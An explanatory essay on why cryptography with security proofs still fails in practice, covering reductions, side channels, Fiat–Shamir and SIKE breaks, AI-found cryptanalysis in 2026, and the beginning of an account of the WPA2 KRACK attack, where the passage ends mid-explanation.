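# Why systems built from proven cryptography are still insecure, and what AI changes

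## What a security proof says

Cryptography studies how to keep information secret and detect forgery when an opponent can read or tamper with messages. Since the early 1980s, much of the field has relied on proofs, in which researchers define what an attacker can do and what counts as a break, then prove a theorem about how well a scheme resists that attacker. Attackers still break into phones, browsers and banks that use schemes proven this way. Sometimes the proof contained an error, but often it was correct and the attacker did something the theorem did not cover. A newer question, and one that is harder to state precisely, is whether similar methods can work for AI systems, whose behaviour comes from training rather than written rules.

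People use the word "cryptography" for four things that fail in different ways. A *primitive* is a basic building block, such as AES, the standard cipher that scrambles 128-bit blocks of data under a secret key. A *protocol* is a set of rules that two or more parties follow to exchange messages using primitives; TLS, which protects traffic between a web browser and a site, is one. An *implementation* is the code that carries out the rules. The *deployed system* is that code running on a particular processor, together with the administrator who configured it and the people who use it. A programmer who writes the secret key into a log file can expose it without contradicting any theorem about AES. In the preface to *A Graduate Course in Applied Cryptography*, Boneh and Shoup (2016) warn that a single specification or programming error can make the most secure cryptosystem completely insecure.

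### The one-time pad

The one-time pad, which Gilbert Vernam patented in 1919, has a security proof that holds even against an attacker with unlimited computing power. The sender and receiver share a key of random bits as long as the message. The sender combines each message bit with the matching key bit using exclusive-or (XOR), which gives 0 when the two bits agree and 1 when they differ. The receiver decrypts the result by XORing it with the same key.

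Take a four-bit message. An army's code book lists 1011 for "attack" and 0010 for "retreat". The enemy owns a copy of the code book and, from other intelligence, puts the chance of an attack at 70%. The general sends "attack" under the key 0110, so the ciphertext is 1011 XOR 0110 = 1101. The enemy intercepts it. If the message was "attack", the key must have been 0110; if it was "retreat", the key must have been 1111. Each of the sixteen possible keys had probability 1/16, so Bayes' rule returns the number the enemy started with:

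$$\Pr[\text{attack}\mid 1101]=\frac{0.7\times\frac{1}{16}}{0.7\times\frac{1}{16}+0.3\times\frac{1}{16}}=0.7$$

More computing power would not help, because trying all sixteen keys produces all sixteen four-bit strings. Reyzin's lecture notes, *Information-Theoretic Encryption*, show more generally that for any $n$-bit message, every ciphertext appears with probability $2^{-n}$, so seeing the ciphertext reveals nothing about the message.

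The theorem needs a fresh key each time. Suppose the general later sends "retreat" under the same key, giving 0010 XOR 0110 = 0100. The enemy XORs the two ciphertexts, and the key cancels:

$$C_1\oplus C_2=(P_1\oplus K)\oplus(P_2\oplus K)=P_1\oplus P_2$$

XORing the two ciphertexts gives 1101 XOR 0100 = 1001, the same result as XORing the two messages, 1011 and 0010. Reusing the key therefore reduces the possible pairs of four-bit messages from 256 to 16. If the enemy sees the troops retreat on the second order, they can infer that it was 0010 and compute the first as 1001 XOR 0010 = 1011. With longer messages in ordinary language, an analyst can guess a word in one and check whether readable text appears in the other.

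Soviet intelligence made this mistake on a large scale. During the German advance on Moscow, the company that produced one-time pads for the KGB printed about 35,000 pages of duplicate key, according to Cryptologic Almanac's *VENONA*, an overview from the US National Security Agency's history series. The Soviets sent the duplicates to distant offices, hoping to limit the damage, but American analysts found the overlaps. The analysts then had to break a code underneath the pad, and Meredith Gardner did not read the first message until February 1946. Of many thousands of messages, they read some part of about 3,000, which was enough to expose several people who had passed atomic secrets to Moscow. The security proof was still correct, but it assumes that key is never reused. The manufacturer had broken that assumption, and a clerk could not tell by looking at a page that it was a duplicate.

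The theorem also covers only secrecy, which is less than the word "secure" suggests. An enemy who can alter messages in transit can flip the first and last bits of 1101 to make 0100, which the receiver will decrypt with the correct key as "retreat". To detect this, the parties need a message authentication code (MAC), a short tag that the sender computes from the message with a secret key.

Claude Shannon proved in 1949 that perfect secrecy requires at least as many possible keys as possible messages. With fewer keys, an enemy could try every one on a ciphertext and rule out any message that never appeared. Encrypting a one-gigabyte film with perfect secrecy would therefore require a gigabyte of fresh key.

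### Games, advantage and reductions

Practical ciphers use a key of 128 or 256 bits to protect gigabytes of data, so they cannot have perfect secrecy. Any proof of their security therefore has to assume that the attacker has limited computing power. Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali laid the foundation for such proofs around 1982. In *Critical Perspectives on Provable Security*, Koblitz and Menezes (2019) divide the method into a description of the protocol, a definition of the adversary, a list of assumptions and the proof itself.

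The definition usually takes the form of a game, which Shoup (2004) describes as a contest between an adversary and a benign "challenger". In the standard game for encryption, the adversary picks two messages of equal length. The challenger encrypts one of them, chosen by coin toss, and returns the ciphertext, and the adversary says which message it was. Because a blind guess is right half the time, the adversary's *advantage* measures how much better it does than guessing, from 0 for a blind guess to 1 for certainty. Being right 75% of the time is an advantage of 0.5. The rules also fix how long the adversary may compute and what else it may request, such as encryptions of other messages. These rules are the adversary model, and the theorem does not cover attacks that break them.

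In 1994, Mihir Bellare, Joe Kilian and Phillip Rogaway proved a theorem about CBC-MAC that shows how the parts of a security proof fit together. Rogaway recounts the history in *Practice-Oriented Provable Security and the Social Construction of Cryptography* (2016). CBC-MAC uses a block cipher such as AES to make an authentication tag for a message. It encrypts the first block of the message, XORs the result into the second block, encrypts that, and continues through the last block. The final output is the tag.

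1. In the forgery game, the adversary may request tags for messages of its choice. It wins by producing a correct tag for a message it never asked about, and its advantage is the probability of winning.
2. The assumption is that, to anyone without the key, the block cipher looks like a random shuffle of all possible blocks. This is a game too. A sealed box holds either the cipher with a hidden key or a random shuffle, and a player who can feed blocks into the box has to guess which.
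3. The *reduction* turns any good forger into a good player of the box game. The player runs the forger as a subroutine, and computes the tags it requests by passing blocks through the box. If the forger succeeds, the player guesses "cipher", and otherwise "shuffle".
4. With the cipher in the box, the forger succeeds as often as it ever does. With a random shuffle in the box, probability theory alone caps its success at a small number. The difference between the two success rates is the player's advantage.

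For $q$ messages, each of $m$ blocks of $n$ bits, this gives

$$\text{Adv}_{\text{forge}}\;\le\;\text{Adv}_{\text{cipher}}+\frac{2m^2q^2}{2^n}$$

Rogaway's example is a billion one-kilobyte messages under AES, where $m=64$, $q\approx2^{30}$ and $n=128$. The last term is then $2^{-55}$, which an engineer can ignore. For the same traffic under DES, an older cipher with 64-bit blocks, the term is $2^{11}$. The proof is still valid, but the bound is useless because a probability can't exceed 1 anyway. The theorem also covers only messages of one fixed length, and CBC-MAC is insecure when lengths vary.

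The security proof for CBC-MAC assumes that AES looks like a random shuffle, which nobody has proved. Damgård points out in *A “proof-reading” of some issues in cryptography* that cryptographers do not know how to prove any concrete problem hard in the sense these theorems need. The evidence for AES is that many capable people have tried to break it and failed. Because of the reduction, their failure is also evidence for CBC-MAC. Other schemes rest on assumptions with a much shorter record, or on an idealised random function in place of a real hash function, and some of those have failed.

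How much confidence carries over depends on how efficient the reduction is. Damgård considers a reduction that turns an attack taking time $T$ into a solution of the hard problem taking time $T^2$. If the hard problem needs at least $2^{80}$ steps, then $T^2\ge2^{80}$, so the reduction guarantees only that the attack needs at least $2^{40}$. At a billion steps a second, $2^{80}$ steps take about 38 million years and $2^{40}$ take 18 minutes. To guarantee that the attack needs $2^{80}$ steps, the designer would have to pick keys large enough that the hard problem needs $2^{160}$. Gaps can be far larger in practice. Koblitz and Menezes report one of $2^{504}$, at reasonable parameters, in a well-known theorem behind lattice-based encryption, a family of schemes meant to resist quantum computers. Unless the hard problem takes more than $2^{504}$ steps, that theorem gives no lower bound on the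 attacker's work.

Damgård thinks even a loose reduction is useful. Daniel Bleichenbacher broke PKCS#1, an older standard for RSA encryption, by sending altered ciphertexts and studying the responses, without solving the RSA problem. Any reduction to the RSA problem, however loose, would have ruled out this attack if its model allowed such queries. A loose proof is therefore little help in choosing key sizes, but it does rule out attacks that bypass the underlying problem, which are the kind that design errors usually allow.

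All of this applies to the protocol as the prover wrote it down, which may differ from the one that ships. When two Bluetooth devices pair, each sends the other a point $(x,y)$ on an elliptic curve and multiplies the point it receives by its own secret number to get a shared key. Both then display a six-digit number, and the owner confirms that the two match. Yehuda Lindell published a proof of this procedure in 2009. Nine years later Eli Biham and Lior Neumann broke it on every implementation, as Koblitz and Menezes recount. Their attacker sits between the devices and changes both $y$-coordinates to zero. The six-digit numbers still match, because Bluetooth computes them from the $x$-coordinates and some random values, ignoring $y$. Multiplying a point with $y=0$ by any even number gives the same trivial result, so when both secret numbers are even, which happens one time in four, both devices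 compute the key zero. Lindell had treated the points as abstract objects and computed the six digits from the whole points, so in his version the owner would have seen two different numbers.

### Proofs about code

*Formal verification* is a proof, checked step by step by software, that a program or design meets its *specification*, a precise statement of what it is meant to do. The engineer writes the specification in a formal logic, along with a model of what each instruction does, and then proves that every possible run of the program satisfies the specification. Testing, by contrast, covers only the inputs someone tried. Murray and van Oorschot (2018), in *Formal Proofs, the Fine Print and Side Effects*, stress that such a proof is about the formal model, while a claim that a deployed system is secure is about the physical world and needs observation to support it.

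A specification can omit a property that everybody wanted. In 2018 Google shipped Android 9 with a tool called Markup for cropping images. Five years later researchers found that Markup only marked the cropped part as cropped and left the data in the file, so someone who cropped a credit card number out of a photograph might have sent it anyway. A proof that the tool displays only the selected region would have succeeded. Böhme (2024), in *Fundamental Challenges in Cybersecurity and a Philosophy of Vulnerability-Guided Hardening*, uses the case to show that people recognise some security properties only after an attack. According to Böhme, a proof guarantees specific properties within a given model and under given assumptions, and a failure in any of the three leaves the system open to attack.

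The *trusted computing base* is everything a security claim relies on without proof that it works correctly. For a verified program, this typically includes the processor, the software that checks the proof, and the compiler, unless someone has verified the compiler too. Gerwin Klein, who helped verify the seL4 operating-system kernel, explained that the proof took 7,500 lines of C "out of the equation" and left attackers and reviewers with the rest. This is a large gain because auditors can concentrate on the unproven parts.

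Checking the assumptions behind a proof is hard. Narges Khakpour and colleagues proved that on ARMv7 processors one program cannot leak information to another through registers or memory. Murray and van Oorschot examined the processor model used in that proof, about 7,000 lines of definitions, and found places where it almost certainly does not match any real chip. For example, ARM's manual allows certain instructions to return an "UNKNOWN" value, which may vary from moment to moment, but the model represents it as one fixed constant. They judge this harmless for the isolation theorem, but the same model could be used to prove that such an instruction always returns the same value, even though the manual allows it to vary. The model also has no clock, so the theorem does not cover an attacker who can measure time.

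### Side channels

A *side channel* is information that leaks through timing, power use or other physical effects that the proof does not model. For example, a function that checks MAC tags might have the specification "accept exactly when the tag is correct". An obvious way to write it is to compare the tags byte by byte and stop at the first mismatch. This program meets the specification, but it runs slightly longer when more of the leading bytes are right. An attacker with accurate timings can try all 256 values for the first byte, keep the slowest, and move on to the second. The attacker can find a 16-byte tag this way within 4,096 tries, while blind search might need $2^{128}$.

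Adi Shamir's lecture slides, *How Cryptosystems Are Really Broken*, contrast the "black box" of mathematical cryptography, where the analyst sees only inputs and outputs, with a "grey box" that makes noise, draws power and shares memory with other programs. One attack that Shamir developed with Dag Arne Osvik and Eran Tromer in 2006 needs only an ordinary program on the same machine as the encryption. Fast AES code looks up values in tables, at positions that depend on the key. The attacking program fills the processor's cache (its small, fast memory) with its own data, triggers one encryption, and then times its access to that data. Slow accesses show which table entries AES used. The attack recovered the full key of a Linux encrypted file system in 65 milliseconds.

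Damgård says that cryptographers can model such leaks in a proof, but Koblitz and Menezes call the effort hopeless. The best-known approach, leakage resilience, assumes that no more than some fraction of the key leaks, perhaps half, and Koblitz and Menezes ask how anyone could establish that about a physical device. A countermeasure against one attack can also help another. Dummy operations hide the key from an attacker who measures timing, but an attacker who induces faults can identify them, because a fault in a dummy operation leaves the output unchanged. Koblitz and Menezes's objection is persuasive against a theorem about all possible leaks, but weaker against a proof that rules out one specific leak, such as branching on a secret.

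The history of TLS illustrates the narrower approach. In 2001 Hugo Krawczyk proved that TLS's way of combining authentication and encryption was secure, in a model that left out padding, the filler that completes a message's last block. In 2003 Brice Canvel and colleagues recovered plaintext by sending altered ciphertexts and using the timing of the receiver's rejections to tell whether the padding or the authentication tag was bad. TLS 1.1, released in 2006, removed most of that timing difference. In 2011 Kenneth Paterson and two colleagues proved that version secure, on the stated condition that an attacker cannot tell why a decryption failed. In 2013 Paterson and Nadhem AlFardan exploited the remaining timing difference.

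### The dispute over "provable security"

The parties to this dispute agree on most of the technical facts. Koblitz and Menezes call "provable security" an oxymoron and prefer the word "argument" to "proof". They argue that "proof" suggests to outsiders both complete certainty and something only specialists can follow, so the people who might have spotted a flaw never look. The point about specialists has some merit. Benjamin Pierce, a leading verification researcher, told Murray and van Oorschot's community that understanding seL4's main theorem well enough for two lectures took about a person-week.

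They also complain that proofs can lead to worse designs. When Krawczyk revised the key-exchange protocol MQV, he left out a check on public keys because his security proof did not seem to need it. MQV's designers had included the check to stop a known attack. His proof turned out to have flaws, and some versions of the new protocol were vulnerable to that attack.

Damgård concedes that the phrase misleads and prefers "security reduction", but wants designers to aim for reductions from the start, because an ingredient that seems to serve only the proof may stop an attack nobody has imagined. The essay's main example is an attacker who records a network's encrypted traffic and then breaks into machines one by one, choosing each based on what the last one revealed. It seems that such an attacker would learn only the messages meant for the captured machines, but the obvious proof of this fails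 because it has to produce fake ciphertexts before it is settled what they should decrypt to. A special kind of encryption repairs the proof, but it requires extra interaction and new key material for every message. Damgård knew of no attack on ordinary encryption in this setting and no proof that none exists, and saw nothing wrong with using it, provided that people understand the risk.

Rogaway defends security proofs from experience. At IBM in the early 1990s, he and Bellare tried to find out what Kerberos, a widely used login service from MIT, was supposed to achieve, and found no paper that defined it. One explanation of Kerberos was a play in which a designer called Athena keeps patching her protocol until Euripides, a friendly attacker, has no more objections. Practice-oriented proofs were meant to replace this patching with a definition of security and a numerical bound, such as the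 one for CBC-MAC.

Such numbers can also be wrong. In 2006 Bellare published a reduction for NMAC, a close relative of the widely used HMAC, and concluded that NMAC with the hash function MD5 was secure for up to $2^{44}$ queries. Koblitz and Menezes noticed that the reduction relies on a pair of messages that must exist but that nobody can feasibly find. The underlying assumption therefore has to hold against attackers who are given equally unobtainable hints, and those attackers do much better. By their reckoning, the guarantee covers at most $2^{22}$ queries, about four million. They could locate the error because Bellare had written down a theorem. One can likewise identify the exact step where Lindell's Bluetooth differs from the real one, which nobody can do with a play. These cases seem to favour keeping the method but dropping the name.

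Learning from a failed proof is harder when people disagree about whether it failed. In 1994 Bellare and Rogaway published a proof for OAEP, a way of preparing messages for RSA encryption, and industry adopted OAEP. In 2001 Victor Shoup showed that the proof had a gap that could not be closed in general, although the scheme is probably sound with RSA. Cryptographers regard that as a mistake by their own standards. Attackers have broken TLS about once a year since Lawrence Paulson published a proof about it in 1999, but some used extensions that did not exist when he was writing, and others used flaws in code that the proof had abstracted away. Verification researchers now tend to describe such work as modelling, and a model is not false just because it is incomplete. This is fair to Paulson, but it also means that two research communities can each treat an attack as outside their responsibility,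 so that neither is obliged to fix anything. This often happens with error handling. Böhme proposes that after each break, researchers routinely fix both the system and the method that failed to predict the break, then look for the next counterexample.

Shamir, one of the three inventors of RSA, gave the practitioner's version in his June 2003 lecture for the 2002 Turing Award. Financial Cryptography's *Turing Lecture by Adi Shamir* (2004) reproduces the slides, where the last of his "three laws of security" is "Cryptography is typically bypassed, not penetrated." According to Kabay (2004), in *RSA founders give perspective on cryptography*, Shamir knew of no major security failure in which hackers had got in by heavy-duty cryptanalysis. The word "typically" allows for exceptions such as VENONA, whose analysts spent years on such cryptanalysis, though on pads that the manufacturer had already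 spoiled.

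## Fiat–Shamir, SIKE and the assumptions under the proofs

Like the CBC-MAC proof, nearly all practical cryptography depends on an unproved assumption. Encryption with short keys and digital signatures both need at least a *one-way function*, which is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse on a typical output. Multiplying two large primes looks like one, but as of December 2026 nobody has proved that any function is one-way. A proof would also show that P and NP differ, because if they were equal, a computer could efficiently reverse any function that is easy to compute. Proving that P and NP differ would not be enough to show that one-way functions exist, because it would show only that some instances of a problem are hard, while cryptography needs hard instances to come up when a computer picks a key at random. In the 1980s Leonid Levin described a specific function that is one-way if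 any function is.

Designers therefore have to choose what to assume. The Fiat–Shamir transform, which blockchains use to check long computations, relies on a hash function behaving as if it were random. SIKE, an encryption scheme meant to resist quantum computers, relied on one problem about elliptic curves being hard to solve. The problem went unsolved for eleven years, until researchers solved it in about an hour on a single processor core.

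### How a hash replaces the verifier

In an *interactive proof*, a prover convinces a verifier that a statement is true by answering random challenges. Suppose the operator of a payment network runs a long program over thousands of transactions and announces the new balances of two accounts. The verifier wants to check them without rerunning the program. The true balances, 3 and 7, are the values of the line $3+4t$ at $t=0$ and $t=1$. A dishonest operator who claims 8 and 11 gets the line $8+3t$ instead. Two different lines cross at most once, and these two cross at $t=5$. The verifier picks a random number $r$, computes the claimed line's value at $t=r$, and asks the operator to prove that the true line has the same value there. The false claim passes only if $r$ is 5. Real protocols do this arithmetic modulo a large prime, so $r$ might be any of about $2^{128}$ numbers.

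The operator still has to prove the value of the true line at $r$. GKR, a protocol named after Shafi Goldwasser, Yael Kalai and Guy Rothblum, treats the program as layers of additions and multiplications. The two parties turn a claim about one layer into a claim about the layer beneath it, using new random challenges each time, until they reach the program's inputs. If some inputs are secret, the operator must *commit* to them at the start by sending a short fingerprint that fixes their values.

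On a blockchain, thousands of computers need to check the same proof, and the prover can't exchange messages with each one. In 1986 Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir suggested that the prover compute each challenge itself by hashing everything the verifier would have seen so far. Here that means the program, the claimed balances and the commitment. Anyone can recompute the hash and check the answers.

This is secure if the hash function is a *random oracle*, an imaginary, perfectly random public function. The prover then can't learn $r$ before choosing a claim, and any change to the claim produces a new, unrelated $r$. Each attempt at the two-balance lie succeeds with probability $2^{-128}$, so the probability that at least one of $2^{60}$ attempts succeeds is only about $2^{-68}$.

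A live verifier would punish a cheater's first failed attempt, but when a hash replaces the verifier, the cheater can keep trying in private until one attempt works. *Fiat-Shamir in the Wild*, by Nguyen, Ho and Biryukov, describes software that splits a signing key among several parties, each of whom must prove that their numbers are well formed. The designers had used a shortcut that let a cheater through about once in $2^{32}$ tries. The flaw affected code from several companies, including the bank ING.

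### Random oracles and real hash functions

Unlike a random oracle, a real hash function has a short description, a program that everyone can read. In *The Random Oracle Methodology, Revisited* (2008, first presented in 1998), Canetti, Goldreich and Halevi used this difference to construct signature and encryption schemes that are provably secure with a random oracle but insecure with every real hash function.

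In a simplified version, a server receives a message $m$, queries the random oracle at $m$, and reveals its secret key if the answer is $f(m)$, where $f$ is the hash function that engineers plan to use. The server almost never reveals its key with a random oracle, but does so for every message once the engineers replace the oracle with $f$.

Canetti and colleagues also show that choosing the hash function at random from a large family, after the server's design is final, does not solve the problem. Their server treats each incoming message as the description of a function, runs that function on the message itself, and reveals its key if the result matches the oracle's answer for the same message. Whichever hash function the engineers pick to replace the oracle, its description is public, so an attacker can send it to the server and get the key.

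No engineer would build such a server, and the three authors call their schemes "unnatural" and made no claim about schemes in use. Bellare and Rogaway had also warned, when they introduced the method, that a random-oracle proof guarantees nothing about a real hash function. Many cryptographers nevertheless took such a proof to mean that a scheme had no structural flaw and that any attack would have to exploit a weakness in the particular hash. The 1998 result showed that this belief is false in general. Practitioners could still reply that every counterexample had an obviously contrived step.

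### Proving a false statement

That reply became harder to make in 2025, when Dmitry Khovratovich, Ron Rothblum and Lev Soukhanov published *How to Prove False Statements*. They attacked a standard protocol built on GKR, and put the trick in the program whose output the protocol certifies. For a program with two outputs, the idea works as follows:

1. The attacker writes a program that takes a secret input, computes the commitment to it, and hashes that commitment with the other public data, exactly as the prover will. The result is the challenge $r$. The program then outputs the two numbers $r$ and $r-1$.
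2. The attacker announces that the outputs are 0 and 0. This is false, since $r$ and $r-1$ cannot both be zero.
3. The attacker chooses a secret input, commits to it, and hashes to get the challenge, which is the same $r$ that the program computes.
4. The claimed line is zero everywhere. The true line through the program's outputs is

$$(1-t)\,r+t\,(r-1)=r-t,$$

which is zero at exactly one point, $t=r$.

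5. The attacker now has to prove that the true line equals 0 at $r$. Since this is correct, the attacker follows the rest of the protocol honestly, and the verifier accepts.

The hash also covers a fingerprint of the program. The program cannot contain its own fingerprint, because adding it would change the fingerprint, but the attacker can supply it as an ordinary input. The attack fails against a live verifier because no program can predict the verifier's random choice. It also fails with a random oracle, because in the usual model the program being proved cannot query the oracle. Both security proofs are therefore correct, but neither covers a program that contains the hash function.

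Replacing the hash function doesn't help, since the attacker can write the new one into the program. The attack requires a system that lets the attacker choose the program and accepts programs deep enough to compute both the hash and the commitment. In a stronger version, Khovratovich and colleagues start from any program and any desired output. They write a second program that gives the same results as the first on every input, then produce an accepted proof that the second program gave the desired output. Even thorough testing of the second program would find nothing wrong with its results.

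One defence is to forbid programs that can compute the hash, but Arnon and Yogev (2025), in *Towards a White-Box Secure Fiat-Shamir Transformation*, call this highly impractical, because engineers choose hash functions for speed and build proof systems for large programs. This ban would also rule out recursive proofs, in which one proof certifies that another is valid, because the program that checks the inner proof must compute the hash to reproduce that proof's challenges.

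Arnon and Yogev instead put a puzzle between the commitment and the challenge. The prover hashes the commitment to get the puzzle, solves it, and hashes the solution along with everything else to get $r$. Solving the puzzle takes more steps than the program being proved performs, so the program cannot compute its own challenge. The verifier receives the solution and only has to check it. They proved this secure in a model where the program can query the random oracle and ordinary Fiat–Shamir fails. The theorem covers three-message protocols, while GKR needs many rounds, and they leave open whether an attacker could exploit a real hash function in some other way. Chen, Huang and colleagues have worked on hash functions that make Fiat–Shamir secure without a random oracle, but only against attackers whose computations have limited depth.

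Schneier (2025), in *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol*, found the attack exciting as theory but did not expect it to lead to any practical break. Researchers have published dozens of papers on odd cases where Fiat–Shamir fails, and he considers this one only slightly less contrived. He also thinks it makes a general security proof for Fiat–Shamir impossible. His practical judgement seems right for a payment network that runs one fixed program that outsiders have read and lets users supply only transactions. It is less reassuring for a service that certifies programs written by strangers, because the stronger version of the attack uses a program that looks ordinary to anyone who only tests it. A commenter on Schneier's post noted that Polyhedra, a company that sells such proof technology, had added mitigations.

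### What programmers leave out of the hash

Deployed systems have mostly failed because of a simpler error. Suppose a programmer forgets to include the claimed balances in the hash. The operator can compute the challenge, find that it is 5, and then choose which balances to claim. The lines for (3, 7) and (8, 11) cross at 5, so the false balances pass.

The security firm OtterSec found this kind of mistake in six proof systems and described them in *Unfaithful Claims* (2026). One was Polyhedra's Expander, which left the public inputs out of the hash until January 2026. An attacker could usually forge a proof by solving a few simple equations. OtterSec turned two of the attacks into public puzzles in which players forge a proof that they know a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem. All six teams have fixed the error, each with one or two lines of code. Nguyen and colleagues found a related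 bug in SnarkJS, a toolkit that nearly 5,400 GitHub projects used. It hashed only the latest message instead of the whole conversation, so an attacker could choose the later messages first and fit the earlier ones to them. The bug lasted from May 2021 to May 2023, and the researchers knew of no theft that resulted.

OtterSec attributes the mistake partly to how academics write. Papers usually describe and prove the interactive protocol, in which the verifier has obviously seen the statement, and leave it to the programmer to decide what to hash. When a system has several modules, each team may assume that another module hashes the statement. Ordinary tests don't catch the omission because they run an honest prover.

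The random-oracle proof assumes that the hash covers the full statement and every earlier message, so a machine-checked proof that the code does this would have caught these errors. A common standard would also help. *Fiat-Shamir Transformation* (Orrù, 2026), a draft for the Crypto Forum Research Group of the Internet Research Task Force, specifies what to hash and in what order, and recommends that a single function both hash each message and write it into the proof. Its security claims are limited to the random oracle model. It also recommends the transformation for recursive proofs, which the usual version of that model cannot express, and it does not cite the 2025 attack.

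### SIKE and the extra points

SIKE failed at a lower level, in the mathematical problem it relied on. An *isogeny* is a map from one elliptic curve to another that preserves the addition of points. In 2011 David Jao and Luca De Feo proposed a key exchange in which Alice starts from a public curve, follows a long secret walk (a sequence of isogenies), and publishes the curve where she ends up. Bob does the same. Each then repeats their own walk from the other's curve, and both arrive at the same shared secret. For this to work, each must also publish where their secret map sends two points fixed in advance.

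Recovering Alice's walk seemed to require searching forwards from the starting curve and backwards from hers until the two searches met. That takes about $2^{108}$ steps for SIKE's smallest parameters, which its designers meant to be as hard to break as AES-128. At a billion steps a second, the search would last about ten million billion years. Public keys with these parameters were only 330 bytes, much smaller than most rivals'. On 5 July 2022 NIST, the US standards agency, advanced SIKE to the fourth round of its competition for post-quantum encryption.

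At the end of that month Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru posted a program that recovered a secret key for those parameters in about an hour on one core, and for the largest parameters in under a day. Their attack used the two extra points and a theorem that Ernst Kani had published in 1997. The attacker guesses the first few steps of Bob's walk, then uses the published points to build a map from a surface made by gluing two elliptic curves together. Kani's theorem implies that if the guess is right, the surface it maps to splits into two curves, which almost never happens after a wrong guess. The attacker can therefore confirm a few steps, guess the next, and continue to the end, much as a timing attack can find a MAC tag one byte at a time.

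There was a warning in 2017, when Christophe Petit used the same extra points to break variants with unbalanced parameters, though not the parameters SIKE used. SIKE's security proof correctly showed that breaking the scheme was as hard as finding the secret map given both the final curve and the extra points. That problem turned out to be easy, so no extension of the proof could have made SIKE secure. Finding a map given only the two curves is still hard as far as anyone knows, and other schemes depend on that.

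Engineers can limit the damage by using two schemes that rest on different mathematical problems. When Google and Cloudflare tried SIKE on real web traffic in 2019, they combined it with an ordinary elliptic-curve key exchange, so an eavesdropper would have had to break both.

### What AI found in 2026

In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* announced two attacks that its researchers had found with the AI model Claude Mythos Preview. One significantly weakens HAWK, a post-quantum signature scheme that NIST was considering as a standard. The model did that work in about 60 hours, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES*. The other speeds up a known type of attack on a version of AES-128 cut from ten rounds to seven. Neither attack affects any system in use.

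The attack on HAWK is easier to check than the one on seven-round AES. The cryptographer Matthew Green, in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), points out that the HAWK attack runs in a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme, so anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers keys. The AES attack is a subtler speed-up, and checking it requires following an argument. A machine-checked proof can help, but a human expert may still have to confirm that the theorem states the intended claim.

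The public-key schemes in use today have been tested for much longer than HAWK. An attacker who can factor the product of two primes in an RSA public key can break the encryption. In 1991 the company behind RSA published a list of such products as a challenge. In 2020 Fabrice Boudot and colleagues factored an 829-bit number from the list with the open-source program CADO-NFS. The computation would have taken a single processor core about 2,700 years. Anyone can verify the answer by multiplying the two factors.

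Designers allow for such computations when they choose key sizes. The best published factoring method is the number field sieve. By the standard estimate of the work it requires, factoring a 1024-bit number takes about 200 times as much work as factoring an 829-bit one, and factoring a 2048-bit number, the size commonly used for RSA keys, takes about 200 billion times as much. NIST no longer approves 1024-bit RSA keys for making signatures. The estimate assumes that nobody has a better method, and SIKE's figure of $2^{108}$ steps depended on the same kind of assumption.

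That assumption is now in some doubt for at least part of today's cryptography. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed that each company, while testing unreleased models, had discovered that some of the cryptography in use on the internet is weaker than people had thought. The flaws are mathematical, so correct code does not avoid them. The companies said that NIST's post-quantum standards are unaffected and that the public faces no immediate threat. They are moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned.

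They did not name an algorithm, and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether an attack is now practical, or is faster than before but would still take billions of years. The recommended remedy suggests that the weakness is in public-key cryptography, because NIST's post-quantum standards replace the public-key schemes used for key exchange and signatures, mainly RSA and elliptic curves, and leave ciphers like AES in place. But this is an inference, and it doesn't show which public-key scheme is weak or by how much.

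The US government's two announcements of 2 December leave it unclear how serious the threat is. In one, the National Security Agency (NSA) called the discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information", while in the other, the NSA and two other agencies found no immediate and widespread threat, according to The Rupture Brief (2026). Both can be true if an attack is expensive or still needs work. Sabin (2026), in *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings from frontier AI*, reports the NSA's warning that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to read once AI breakthroughs mature. A message that must stay secret for twenty years may therefore be at risk today, even if nobody can read it yet.

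The replacements also depend on unproven assumptions. NIST's main post-quantum standards rely on the hardness of lattice problems, for which the known reductions can be extremely loose, and cryptographers have studied these problems for less time than factoring. Many web connections already combine a lattice scheme with an elliptic-curve one, just as Google and Cloudflare combined SIKE with an elliptic-curve scheme. If the undisclosed weakness is a serious one in elliptic curves, those connections will depend on the lattice scheme alone.

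In July, Green saw a good side to the timing (quoted in Willison, 2026). The world is choosing new public-key algorithms just as AI becomes good at breaking them, so weak candidates may fall before anyone relies on them. He made an exception for a future in which AI undermines all the hard problems, or we turn out to live in "Minicrypt", Russell Impagliazzo's name for a world that has one-way functions but no public-key encryption. People there could still encrypt messages with a key they had shared in advance, but two strangers could not agree on a secret key while someone else listened in. Nobody has proved that secure public-key encryption is possible, so we could be living in such a world.

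## Wi-Fi: two proven parts and an insecure combination

A protocol can fail even when its primitives are as strong as assumed. WPA2, which protected most Wi-Fi networks for years, normally encrypts with AES, and the researchers who broke WPA2 did not break AES. The protocol has two main parts. In the *handshake*, a phone or laptop (the client) and the network's access point (in most homes, the router) agree on a fresh session key. An encryption mode then uses that key to protect each packet. Jakob Jonsson published a security proof for the encryption mode in 2002, and Changhua He and four colleagues published one for the handshake in 2005. For more than a decade, the handshake's only known weakness was that an attacker could guess a weak password. In 2017, Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens of KU Leuven decrypted WPA2 traffic without knowing the password, using a method they called a key reinstallation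 attack, or KRACK.

### Four messages and a counter

To encrypt a packet in WPA2, the sender uses AES to turn the session key and a *nonce*, here a counter that goes up by one with each packet, into a *keystream* of random-looking bits. It then XORs the keystream with the packet. The receiver computes the same keystream to decrypt it. CBC-MAC supplies a tag to detect tampering. Jonsson's proof requires that no nonce repeats under the same key, because a repeated nonce gives a repeated keystream.

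The handshake starts from a master key that both devices already hold, which in a home network comes from the Wi-Fi password. It has four messages, which Vanhoef, in *Key Reinstallation Attacks*, describes as follows:

1. The access point sends the client a random number.
2. The client picks its own random number and computes the session key from both numbers, the master key and the two devices' hardware addresses. It sends its number to the access point, with a MAC tag made from the new key.
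3. The access point computes the same session key and checks the tag. It then sends the client the *group key*, which all clients on the network share for receiving broadcasts.
4. The client sends a confirmation and *installs* the session key, which means that it starts encrypting with the key and sets the packet counter to zero. The access point installs the key when the confirmation arrives.

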